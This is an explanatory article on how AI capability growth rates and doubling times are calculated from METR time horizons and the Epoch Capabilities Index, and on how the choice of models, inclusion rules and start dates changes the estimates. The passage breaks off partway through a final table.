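# How the choice of models changes estimates of AI capability growth

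## What is a capability growth rate, and how is it calculated?

A capability growth rate is how fast AI models are improving on some measure. To calculate it, an analyst chooses a set of models, plots each model's score against a date, fits a straight line and reads off the slope. If the score grows by a roughly constant multiple, the slope converts into a doubling time, which is normally what a statement such as "AI capability doubles every four months" refers to. Forecasters then extend the line. In 2025, for example, researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, extended theirs to predict that models would handle month-long software tasks sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

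The slope depends a good deal on which models are included in the fit. In its January 2026 release of measurements, METR (2026) gave three doubling times: 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. These correspond to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. The three estimates come from largely the same measurements, because moving the start date forward mostly just drops the older models from the fit.

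### From task attempts to a time horizon

METR measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model has a predicted 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure with a set of 170 tasks now called TH1. One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a financial back-testing tool with custom graphics-card code takes eight hours.

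The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks, they had no usable human time, so they estimated one. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times using a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools such as a command line. The researchers counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, they set the pass mark at human level.

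This leaves, for each model, a long list of successes and failures on tasks of known length. Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to that list:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. In practice it falls off slowly. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon. If the ratio is five, the curve implies that a model succeeds about 35% of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and fails about 35% of the time on tasks half as long.

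The minutes in a time horizon describe how hard a task is for a person, not how long an AI system can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the organisation publishes its estimates, warns against this misreading, which is common, and notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with automatic scoring, and the human times are those of a capable newcomer to the project, so a two-hour horizon is weak evidence of how an AI system would do on two hours of other work,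 such as legal work.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, that release dates enter only when someone plots the horizons, after they have been estimated. METR therefore found the exponential trend in the data rather than building it into the method. Calculating the growth rate is a separate second step that requires its own decisions.

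### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

The second widely used measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It addresses the problem that no single benchmark, a standard test on which developers score their models, lasts long enough to show a trend over many years. Models all score near zero on a benchmark that is much too hard and near 100% on one that is much too easy. According to Epoch AI, a benchmark can be used to compare models only while their scores fall between these extremes, and models now pass through that range quickly.

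The answer of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, was to estimate the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together. They gave each model m one capability number, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The curve has the same shape as METR's, but the ECI's difficulty values are inferred from the models' scores, whereas METR's come from human working times, set before any AI model attempts the task. The ECI's method relies on models that took more than one test. If several models took both an easy test and a hard one, and all did much better on the easy test, the fit can match those scores only by placing the hard test higher on the scale. An old model that took only the easy test and a new model that took only the hard one can then be placed on the same scale, although they never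 answered the same question.

Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's public index now combines 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a general score. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the fit with better-justified uncertainty estimates.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that using one number per model is a simplification. Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than predicted from their capability numbers. On GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Still, the fit reproduces most scores reasonably well on benchmarks with plenty of data.

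The ECI has no doubling time because its formula doesn't fix a zero. Capability and difficulty affect a score only through their difference, C − D, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the fit unchanged. Stretching the whole scale also leaves it unchanged if the slopes shrink to match, so both the zero and the unit have to be chosen. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI originally set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

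On the first of these scales, GPT-5's capability number is about 1.7 times GPT-4's. Adding 10 to every model's number reduces that ratio to 1.09 without changing what either model can do, so ratios of capability numbers, including doublings, are meaningless. The gap between the two models stays at 1.05 units after the shift, which is why ECI growth is measured in units (or points) per year. Ho and colleagues estimated growth of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, for models that set a record when they were released. Growth rates in two periods can also be compared, because stretching the scale multiplies both rates by the same factor.

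Researchers can derive a doubling time from the ECI by converting its capability scores into METR's time horizons, which are measured in minutes. For models with both measures, Ho and colleagues found that the capability score predicted the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). Their conversion turns growth of 0.55 units a year into a 7.6-fold yearly increase in the predicted time horizon. The paper gives the horizon's doubling time as roughly four months in a footnote and five months in the main text.

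Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that one has doubled, but each doubling may not be an equal amount of progress. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius are for temperature. Lewis concludes that claims about exponential improvement or small increments apply to the measure and may not carry over to capability.

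Nguyen and Fithian found evidence of this for METR's tasks. They fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, and it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. But when they estimated the models' underlying ability directly and rescaled it, the result nearly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). This supports the overall shape of METR's trend more than it supports reading every point on it literally as minutes.

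### Fitting the line

A quantity that grows by a constant multiple makes a curve on an ordinary plot and a straight line on a logarithmic one. METR also tried a linear and a hyperbolic trend on the models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. The usual procedure is then to take the base-2 logarithm of each horizon, so that one step up the vertical axis is one doubling, and to fit

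log2(horizon) = a + b × date

by ordinary least squares. This method chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Writing x for a model's date, y for its log2 horizon, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages, the slope is

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

If dates are measured in days, b is the number of doublings per day and the doubling time is 1/b days. A doubling time of T days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/T) per year.

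Two models are enough to illustrate the calculation. On the TH1 tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 had one of 137 minutes in August 2025, 877 days later. The horizon grew by a factor of 137/5.4, or about 25. The base-2 logarithm of that factor gives the number of doublings, about 4.7. Dividing 877 days by the number of doublings gives a doubling time of about 188 days.

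With only two models, the fitted line passes through both points. A third model, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, has a horizon of 8.5 minutes as measured by METR. The two-model line predicts about 13 minutes for that date, so the new point lies below it. The least-squares line for all three models is lower on the left and steeper, with a doubling time of about 181 days, a week shorter than with two models. A real fit involves a dozen or more such decisions about what to include.

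Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 207 days for their full set of models, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, a method that imitates repeating the study. They redrew task families at random from the ones they had, then tasks within families, then attempts within tasks, and recalculated the trend, repeating the process 10,000 times. Errors common to all models largely cancel out of the doubling time. If the tasks are easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, which moves the line up without changing its slope. This is why Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the trend than in any single model's horizon.

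The bootstrap used the same models, with the same dates, in all 10,000 repetitions. The interval therefore reflects random variation in which tasks and attempts were sampled, but not how the estimate would change with a different list of models.

### Four choices behind one number

Anyone who fits such a line has to settle at least four things:

- Which models count. METR had TH1 horizons for 33 models, of which 17 were record-setting, meaning that they scored higher than every earlier model. A fit can use the 17, all 33, or something in between, such as the record-setters plus near-frontier models that came close.
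- Which window of dates to fit, from the first model to the last.
- Which date each model carries. Kwa and colleagues used the day on which the developer first publicly announced the model, but there are other candidates.
- Which laboratories to include.

Some models are already missing from the data when an analyst chooses which to include. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because it cannot evaluate every release. In 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon estimate. The ECI similarly leaves out models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks.

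Statisticians call this latitude analyst degrees of freedom. Several choices are defensible and give somewhat different results, but the reader usually sees only one result. Even with just two options for each of the four decisions, there are sixteen specifications, or complete ways of doing the analysis. An analyst who tries several and reports only the most striking result misleads readers. A milder problem remains when a careful analyst runs only one, because an equally careful colleague might have run another, and the published interval doesn't account for the difference between their results.

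Some decisions in the analysis matter less than the choice of start date. Kwa and colleagues varied the statistical settings used to calculate the horizons, including task weights, and reported that the trend was not sensitive to them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human working times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. By comparison, changing the start date in METR's January release cut the doubling time by more than half.

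The choice of models can change how a capability graph looks. In November 2026, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw one of METR's capability graphs several times: without trend lines, with public models only, with only Anthropic's Opus models, and with new trend lines that left out the smaller Sonnet models. dprkay had expected a sudden jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos model and a moderate acceleration after it. METR's assessment had argued against a jump on its own, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fit the points quite well. This informal exercise by one forum user settles nothing about Mythos, but it shows that the same points can fit more than one account of growth.

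Some of these choices are easier once the purpose of the growth rate is clear, because people use the term for two different things. It can mean how fast the best available model is improving, which is the natural measure for someone worried about when a dangerous ability will first appear. Weaker models released later don't affect this rate. The term can also mean how fast models in general are improving, which matters more for what a typical new release can do. The sample for this second rate should include the weaker models.

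GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in July 2024, illustrates the difference. Ho and colleagues estimate its capability at 1.66, barely above the 1.60 of the original GPT-4, released 16 months earlier, and below the 1.81 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already available. In a fit of all models, GPT-4o-mini pulls the line down around its release date. A fit of only the best available models excludes it, so its release does not register as a decline in frontier capability.

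## Should the line go through record-setting models only, or through all models?

A line through record-setting models is the natural way to estimate how fast the best available AI is improving, and both METR and Epoch AI use it by default. But models set records partly by luck, and luck matters more as evaluators test more models. A line through all models avoids this problem, but its slope depends on which weaker models evaluators chose to test. On METR's TH1 data from March 2023 to November 2025, the doubling time is about 173 days using only record-setting models and about 158 days using all models. Other defensible rules for choosing models give between 143 and 181 days.

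### Six ways to choose the points

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) defines four rules:

- **SOTA on release.** The points are the record-setters only.
- **Named releases.** The points are the mainline numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- **Daily maximum.** There is one point per day, equal to the best score that any model had reached by then. The series stays flat between records and jumps at each one.
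- **Daily interpolated maximum.** There is again one point per day, but the series climbs in a straight line from each record to the next.

An analyst can also fit the line to all models, or to those that ranked among the top few when they came out, for instance the top three.

Each rule addresses a different problem. SOTA on release prevents weak models from lowering the line. Named releases prevent lucky scores from affecting which models are selected, because the analyst can write the list without looking at scores. The daily maximum gives every month the same weight, whereas a fit with one point per record gives more weight to months with more records.

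Epoch AI points out that more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and interpolation corrects for this. Suppose the laboratories' best internal models improve by a steady two doublings a year, and the public gets a new one once a year. The best public model matches the best internal one on release day and is two doublings behind just before the next release, so on average it is one doubling behind. If releases then start coming every two months, the average lag falls to a sixth of a doubling. The daily maximum therefore gains an extra five-sixths of a doubling, although the internal models improve no faster than before. Interpolation removes this gain because it connects the release-day points, which all lie on the steady trend.

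Whether the gain is an error depends on the question. Someone who wants to measure what the public can use on an average day should count it. Interpolation also has the drawback of assigning to the days between two records a capability that no released model yet had.

A daily series can make a dataset look larger than it is. The 13 record-setters in the TH1 example below produce 987 daily points, and a standard formula for the uncertainty of a slope would treat those as 987 separate pieces of evidence. Epoch AI allowed for this when checking the stability of its results by dropping blocks of consecutive days from the daily series instead of single days. Its broad conclusions about acceleration held under all four rules.

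### Few models set records, and some by very little

Epoch AI's earlier analysis of the ECI covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted the line only to the 17 that had the highest score to date when they were released, which left out almost nine in ten.

The filter removes a much smaller share of the models in METR's data, where 17 of 33 models in TH1 and 11 of 14 in TH1.1 were record-setters. This is because much of the selection happens when METR chooses which models to test. For TH1.1, METR re-measured fewer than half of the TH1 models, and one of its reasons for skipping a model was that the model was far from the frontier at release. The December 2025 essay *How to game the METR plot* criticizes METR for adding models when it thinks they are likely to push the frontier. METR says it prioritizes evaluations that help assess risks from autonomous AI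 and sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. A fit to "all models" in METR's data therefore includes only the models METR chose to test.

Some models set records by very small margins. On the ECI, GPT-5 Pro scored 150.33 in October 2025, beating GPT-5's record of 150.00. GPT-5.1 scored 150.25 a month later, 0.08 points short of the record, so it has no effect on a line through record-setting models only. Its uncertainty interval runs from 148.8 to 152.0, about 40 times as wide as that gap. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.8 points in February 2024, with an interval almost 13 points wide.

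The list of record-setters also changes with the measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both set records in TH1. Neither did on the ECI, where Gemini 1.5 Pro was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 was ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. TH1 has no score for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so we can't tell whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have held the time-horizon record if METR had tested both.

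### METR's inclusion rule

METR's first published doubling time, seven months, came from a hand-picked list of strong models rather than only record-setters. In the original version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues explain that they mostly chose models they had already evaluated, so that they could reuse the software around them. They added GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to extend the series backwards. They describe an exploratory set as "frontier and near-frontier" but give no threshold for either word. The main fit used 11 models, including Claude 3 Opus, whose horizon of 6.4 minutes was below the 8.6 minutes that the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had already reached.

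By January 2026, METR was counting "SoTA models" separately, and Epoch AI says that it and METR both default to models that were state of the art on release. The rule still leaves room for interpretation. METR counts 17 record-setters in TH1, but applying the rule strictly to Epoch AI's copy of the same table gives at most 16, and only if GPT-3.5 is dated before GPT-4.

The missing model is probably GPT-4o. Epoch AI's copy lists it under November 2024, the date of the version METR tested, and by then its 9.2-minute horizon was far from a record. But OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, when 9.2 minutes would have narrowly beaten GPT-4's 8.6. Adding GPT-4o at its May date to the record-setters since March 2023 shortens the doubling time from 173 days to 166, close to the 165 days METR publishes for TH1 models since 2023. If this reconstruction is right, the doubling time changes by about a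 week depending on the date used for one model, which would have beaten the record by only 36 seconds.

### Why a record is partly luck

Suppose that an evaluator tests several models of exactly equal ability, and that each score contains its own random error. The highest score will usually belong to a model with a positive error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average excess of the best score over the true ability depends only on the number of models:

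| Equal models tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations |
| 4 | 1.03 standard deviations |
| 16 | 1.77 standard deviations |

Using only record-setting models favors those whose scores overestimate their capability by chance, and the bias builds up over time. Once such a model sets a record, an equally capable successor is included only if its score is an even larger overestimate. Otherwise the rule excludes it, along with the evidence that the record was too high. Later scores can't lower a record, so the errors in the included scores are mostly positive.

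A constant excess, like any error common to all models, does not change the slope. The slope becomes too steep if the excess grows, which happens when evaluators test more models.

METR's data allow a rough estimate of the size of this effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the confidence interval for one model's horizon often extends by a factor of two in both directions. A 95% interval covers about two standard deviations on either side, so one standard deviation is about half a doubling. If the number of equally capable models competing for the record rises from 4 to 16, the expected overestimate of the record-setter's horizon grows by 0.74 standard deviations, or about 0.4 doublings. Over the 986 days of the TH1 example, that would make a true doubling time of 185 days look like 173 days.

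The number of models tested did grow by about this much. TH1 has three models from 2023, 11 from 2024 and 17 from 2025, by the dates in Epoch AI's copy. Still, 0.4 doublings is probably too high. The models don't all have an equal chance of setting a record, since a new model's score is usually close to those of a few recent models and well above those of most older ones. More importantly, much of the error is common to all the models.

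Each model's error is the sum of c, which is the same for every model, and e, which is its own. The best score has an error of c plus the largest e, and only the largest e grows with the number of models. If the errors of two models have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of e is √(1 − ρ) times that of the whole error. At an illustrative correlation of 0.75, the standard deviation of e is half that of the whole error, so the 0.4 spurious doublings shrink to 0.2.

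Kwa and colleagues report that the errors are highly correlated. One possible shared error is a systematic mistake in the human working times. ErnestScribbler estimates that a mistake as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The noise can also shrink or grow over time. On the ECI, the interval for GPT-4 is 18 points wide, while GPT-5 Pro's is less than five. Early records may therefore owe more to luck than recent ones, which would make the line too flat. In TH1, the noise is greatest for recent models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5, the last record-setter, runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes.

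A record-setter's lead can nearly disappear when the models are measured again. In TH1, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, more than 50% longer than the original's 5.4. When METR re-measured both on the TH1.1 tasks, the horizons were 3.6 and 3.5 minutes. In contrast, the estimates for later record-setters o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 all rose. This is only a weak test of whether the records were due to luck, though, because METR kept most of the old tasks, and a model that was lucky on those would keep much of its advantage.

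A few tasks can contribute a lot to a record, even when nobody has cheated. Claude Opus 4.6, which held the record in March 2026, had a horizon of almost 12 hours on all tasks but only 7 hours 11 minutes on METR's private tasks. That is a fall of 40%, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. METR traced the difference almost entirely to a handful of public research-engineering tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0–50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86–100%. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the frontier passed through during 2025, and notes that one or two extra successes there raise a horizon significantly.

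### What an all-model line measures

Fitting the line to all models avoids selecting them by score, so lucky and unlucky scores are equally likely to be included and their errors tend to cancel out. It also uses more of the data. But the mix of models changes from year to year.

A change in the mix of models tested can make growth look faster than it is. Suppose that large models double their horizon every 180 days, and that small models do the same but are always two doublings behind. In the first year an evaluator tests equal numbers of both, so the average model is one doubling behind the large ones. Two years later the evaluator tests only large models. The average has risen by the four doublings that both groups achieved, plus one from the change in the mix, so the apparent doubling time is about 145 days even though each group still doubled every 180 days.

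The ECI data contain a shift of this sort. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, a tiny programming model from November 2023, has a score of 52, which is 74 points below GPT-4, the record-holder at the time. The small models from 2025 in the same table are much closer to the record. GPT-4.1 nano, for example, scored 130.5 when the record was 144. Small models improved a great deal in between, but a 2025 model called small is also a different kind of product from one with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). A line through all the models cannot separate the improvement from the change in what kind of model is called small.

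The bias can also go the other way. If evaluators tested only flagships at first and added cheap models later, the line would be lower at its late end and growth would look slower than it was.

### The same table under each rule

The doubling times below are new calculations from Epoch AI's copy of the TH1 table, not published estimates. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* confirms that the horizons come directly from METR. Each doubling time comes from a least-squares line fitted to the logarithm of the horizons, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

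| Rule | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily interpolated maximum | 13 | 181 days | 4.1-fold |
| Record-setters | 13 | 173 days | 4.3-fold |
| Daily maximum | 13 | 173 days | 4.3-fold |
| Named releases | 11 | 168 days | 4.5-fold |
| All models except GPT-3.5 | 30 | 158 days | 5.0-fold |
| Three best at release | 20 | 155 days | 5.1-fold |
| All models | 31 | 143 days | 5.8-fold |

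The named releases are GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Another analyst might reasonably add GPT-4 Turbo or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

All seven results fall within the interval of 129 to 211 days that METR gives for TH1 models since 2023, but they still differ enough to matter to a forecaster. Five more doublings take about two and a half years at the slowest rate in the table and just under two years at the fastest.

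Interpolation gives an estimate eight days slower than the daily maximum does, as expected from the release dates. The first two gaps between records were 237 and 227 days, and the next ten averaged 52 days.

Adding models that didn't set a record makes growth look faster because it lowers the early part of the line more than the late part, making the line steeper. The six such models released between January and November 2024 are on average two doublings below the line through the record-setters, while the 11 released later are on average only 0.9 doublings below it.

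Much of this comes from the mix of models in each group. The early group consists of Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, two updates of GPT-4, and two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B. The later group includes four models from frontier laboratories: o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These four average 0.1 doublings below the record line, while the other seven in the later group average 1.4 doublings below it.

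The table offers little evidence that weaker developers were catching up, which could make part of the narrowing real. DeepSeek is the only such developer with several models in the later group, and its four releases between December 2024 and May 2025 show no sign of catching up. They lie 1.4, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.5 doublings below the line.

The all-model result also depends heavily on a few points. Removing the two Qwen models raises the doubling time from 158 days to 171, almost the same as for the record-setters, but removing all eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, gives 156. Including GPT-3.5 alone shortens the doubling time by 15 days, mostly because of its date. Epoch AI's copy uses the September 2023 date of the variant that METR tested, which places GPT-3.5's 36-second horizon half a year after GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes.

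Fitting the line to the three best models at each release makes it steeper here than fitting it to the record-setters or to all models. The top-three rule includes the GPT-4 updates of January and April 2024 and Claude 3 Opus, all with horizons between five and seven minutes. These came out during a seven-month stretch in which no model in the table beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4. The record rule leaves them out, so its line passes well above what anyone released in those months. Including them lowers the line there, so it has to rise more steeply to reach the later models. The exact cut-off makes little difference, since including every model within a factor of two of the current record gives 21 models and the same doubling time of 155 days.

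The early models also call for caution because, apart from GPT-3.5, every model in the table from March 2023 to November 2024 has a horizon between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that within this range, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. The gaps of one to three doublings that tilt the all-model line may therefore represent fairly small differences in ability. A slight improvement could also have been enough to set a record in that period.

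### The case for each rule

Using only record-setters is the best choice for anyone watching for the first appearance of a dangerous ability. It is also practical, because an evaluator with limited time can skip models that have no chance of a record. The rule works worst when several models are nearly tied. Claude Opus 4 had a horizon of 86 minutes against 91 for o3, so the rule discards METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4 entirely.

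Including the top few models uses such near misses, so the result depends less on which contender got lucky. However, the analyst has to pick a cut-off and should show results for more than one. The mix of near-frontier models also changes, as the 2024 stall shows.

Named releases give the strongest protection against luck, because the analyst can fix the list before seeing the scores. But the analyst then depends on names that companies choose for marketing reasons. A developer can call a big improvement a minor update or give a small one a new version number. Epoch AI's version also covers only three laboratories, so it would exclude Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which set a TH1 record in July 2025.

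The daily maximum suits questions about access, such as what the best tool was on a typical day of a given year. The interpolated version is a better measure of the underlying pace of development, especially over a period when labs began releasing models more often.

A line through all models suits questions about the typical new release, but it is only meaningful if the mix of models stays stable. One way to correct for a changing mix is to sort the models into groups, such as flagships, small models and open-weight models, and fit parallel lines with a separate starting level for each group. A change in the proportions then no longer counts as growth. Another is to follow a single product line, such as Anthropic's Sonnet models, from one version to the next. METR's table, with 30 models over 32 months, is too small to do either well, but the ECI, with 149 models, is better suited to both.

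## How much do the first and last models matter?

The seven rules compared so far all covered the same dates, March 2023 to November 2025, and their doubling times were within 38 days of each other. Moving the start date has a bigger effect. In its January 2026 release, METR gave doubling times for three start dates on both of its task sets, with 95% intervals for some of them:

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
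|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days (no interval) |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days (no interval) | 88.6 days (no interval) |

METR didn't re-measure any model from before 2023 for TH1.1, so the 196.5-day estimate uses the old TH1 scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Two more years of growth at the three TH1.1 rates would multiply the time horizon by about 13, 48 or 300. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1. Two years later, the best model would have a horizon of about 70 hours at the slowest rate, 255 hours at the middle one and 1,600 hours at the fastest. Counting 167 working hours to a month, as Kwa and colleagues do, the horizon would be less than half a month at the slowest rate and nearly ten months at the fastest.

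The published intervals capture little of the uncertainty from the choice of start date, because METR's bootstrap always uses the same models. The interval for TH1.1 models since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and the estimates for both other start dates fall outside it. The fastest estimates, which are for models since 2024, have no interval.

### Why the ends of the series matter most

In a least-squares fit, a model's influence on the slope depends on how far its date is from the average date. If model i's log2 horizon changes by d, the slope changes by

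d × (x_i − x̄) / Sxx, where Sxx = Σ(x − x̄)²

Here x_i is the model's date and x̄ is the average date of all models in the fit. Sxx is the sum of the models' squared distances from that average. A model released on the average date has no effect on the slope, however wrong its score is, because changing the score only moves the whole line up or down. Scores further from the average date affect the slope more, which statisticians call leverage.

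The calculations in the rest of this section are new and, like those for the inclusion rules, use Epoch AI's copy of the TH1 table. The 13 record-setters since March 2023 have a doubling time of 173 days, or 0.00579 doublings per day. Their average date is in late December 2024, and Sxx is about 1,022,000 square days. GPT-4 came out 656 days before the average date. Halving its horizon means d = −1, so the slope changes by

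−1 × (−656) / 1,022,000 = +0.00064 doublings per day

The doubling time falls to about 155 days. Claude Opus 4.5, at the other end of the series, came out 330 days after the average date. Doubling its horizon also makes the line steeper, but by only half as much, and the doubling time falls to about 163 days.

GPT-4 has more leverage than Claude Opus 4.5 because it is more isolated. Seven of the 13 record-setters came out in 2025, which pulls the average release date away from GPT-4's. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also came out only five days before Claude Opus 4.5, so an error in one can partly offset an error in the other. The nearest record-setter to GPT-4 came out eight months later.

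Errors of this size are realistic. METR's interval for GPT-4's horizon runs from 2.5 to 9.7 minutes, and moving GPT-4 alone from the bottom to the top of it changes the doubling time from 153 days to 191. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is much wider, spanning three and a half doublings compared with two for GPT-4, but moving that model from the bottom to the top has a slightly smaller effect, changing the doubling time from 187 days to 155. Both ranges of doubling times somewhat overstate the real uncertainty, because part of each model's error is shared by all the models and doesn't affect the slope.

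METR's re-measurement shows the leverage of early models. Replacing only the scores of the two 2023 GPT-4 versions in the TH1 series with their lower TH1.1 scores cuts the doubling time from 173 days to 149. Replacing only the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 with their higher TH1.1 scores cuts it to 166. METR attributes the faster trend to both changes. By this calculation, more of it comes from the revised scores of the two GPT-4 versions, which were already more than two years old.

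The choice between record-setters and a daily maximum also changes how much each model affects the estimated doubling time. Under the daily maximum, a model's influence grows with the time it holds the record. Claude Opus 4.5 holds it for one day of the series, so doubling its horizon changes the doubling time by less than a day. GPT-4 holds it for 237 days, and halving its horizon reduces the doubling time from 173 days to about 145. The daily maximum is therefore much more sensitive to a fluke at the start of the series than to one at the end.

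A longer series reduces the influence of most individual models. Extending the series of record-setting models back to GPT-2 and GPT-3 gives a doubling time of about 188 days. Halving GPT-4's horizon then changes the doubling time by only two days, and doubling Claude Opus 4.5's horizon changes it by three. But GPT-2 is now the early model isolated from the rest, so halving its horizon changes the doubling time by eight or nine days. METR estimates GPT-2's horizon at about two seconds, and the lower end of the interval rounds to zero.

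### Starting in a flat stretch

GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo had a horizon of 6.6 minutes in April 2024, an increase of less than a third of a doubling in almost 13 months. Horizons then rose quickly. A fit that starts near the end of such a flat period includes the rise but leaves out most of the slow growth before it.

Two published estimates for 2024 show how much the choice of first and last models can matter. Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 104 days using models from 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated about 185 days for the same year.

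The TH1 table suggests how both can be right. During 2024, the record time horizon rose from 8.6 minutes, set by the November 2023 version of GPT-4, to 39 minutes, set by OpenAI's o1. That is 2.2 doublings in the 407 days between the two releases, or one every 185 days. But the first well-known model of 2024 in the table is Claude 3 Opus, which had a horizon of 6.4 minutes in February. Measuring from Claude 3 Opus to o1 gives 2.6 doublings in 292 days, or one every 112 days. The second calculation starts almost four months later and from a lower score, even though the better GPT-4 was still available.

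The start date and the inclusion rule therefore have to be considered together. No model set a record in the first five months of 2024, so a fit of record-setters "since 2024" really starts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. Adding Claude 3 Opus and the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which set a record, moves the start back to February and adds two low points there:

| Start date | Record-setters only | With Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo |
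|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 173 days | 158 days |
| January 2024 | 140 days | 126 days |

Each choice shortens the doubling time, and combining them shortens it further. Two years of growth would be about 19-fold at the top-left rate in the table and 56-fold at the bottom-right rate. METR's own TH1 estimate of the doubling time since 2024 is 109 days, shorter than any in the table, presumably because METR used a somewhat different set of models or dates.

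Starting in 2024 also calls for caution because some of the rapid growth that year may reflect a fairly small gain in ability. The record climbed from 8.6 to 39 minutes, mostly within the 2-to-30-minute range, and Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changes across that range.

### Ending on a surprise

The other end of the series moves every time a new model comes out. Starting from GPT-4 each time, an analyst who repeated the record-setter fit during 2025 would have got these results:

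| Last model in the fit | Release | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 214 days |
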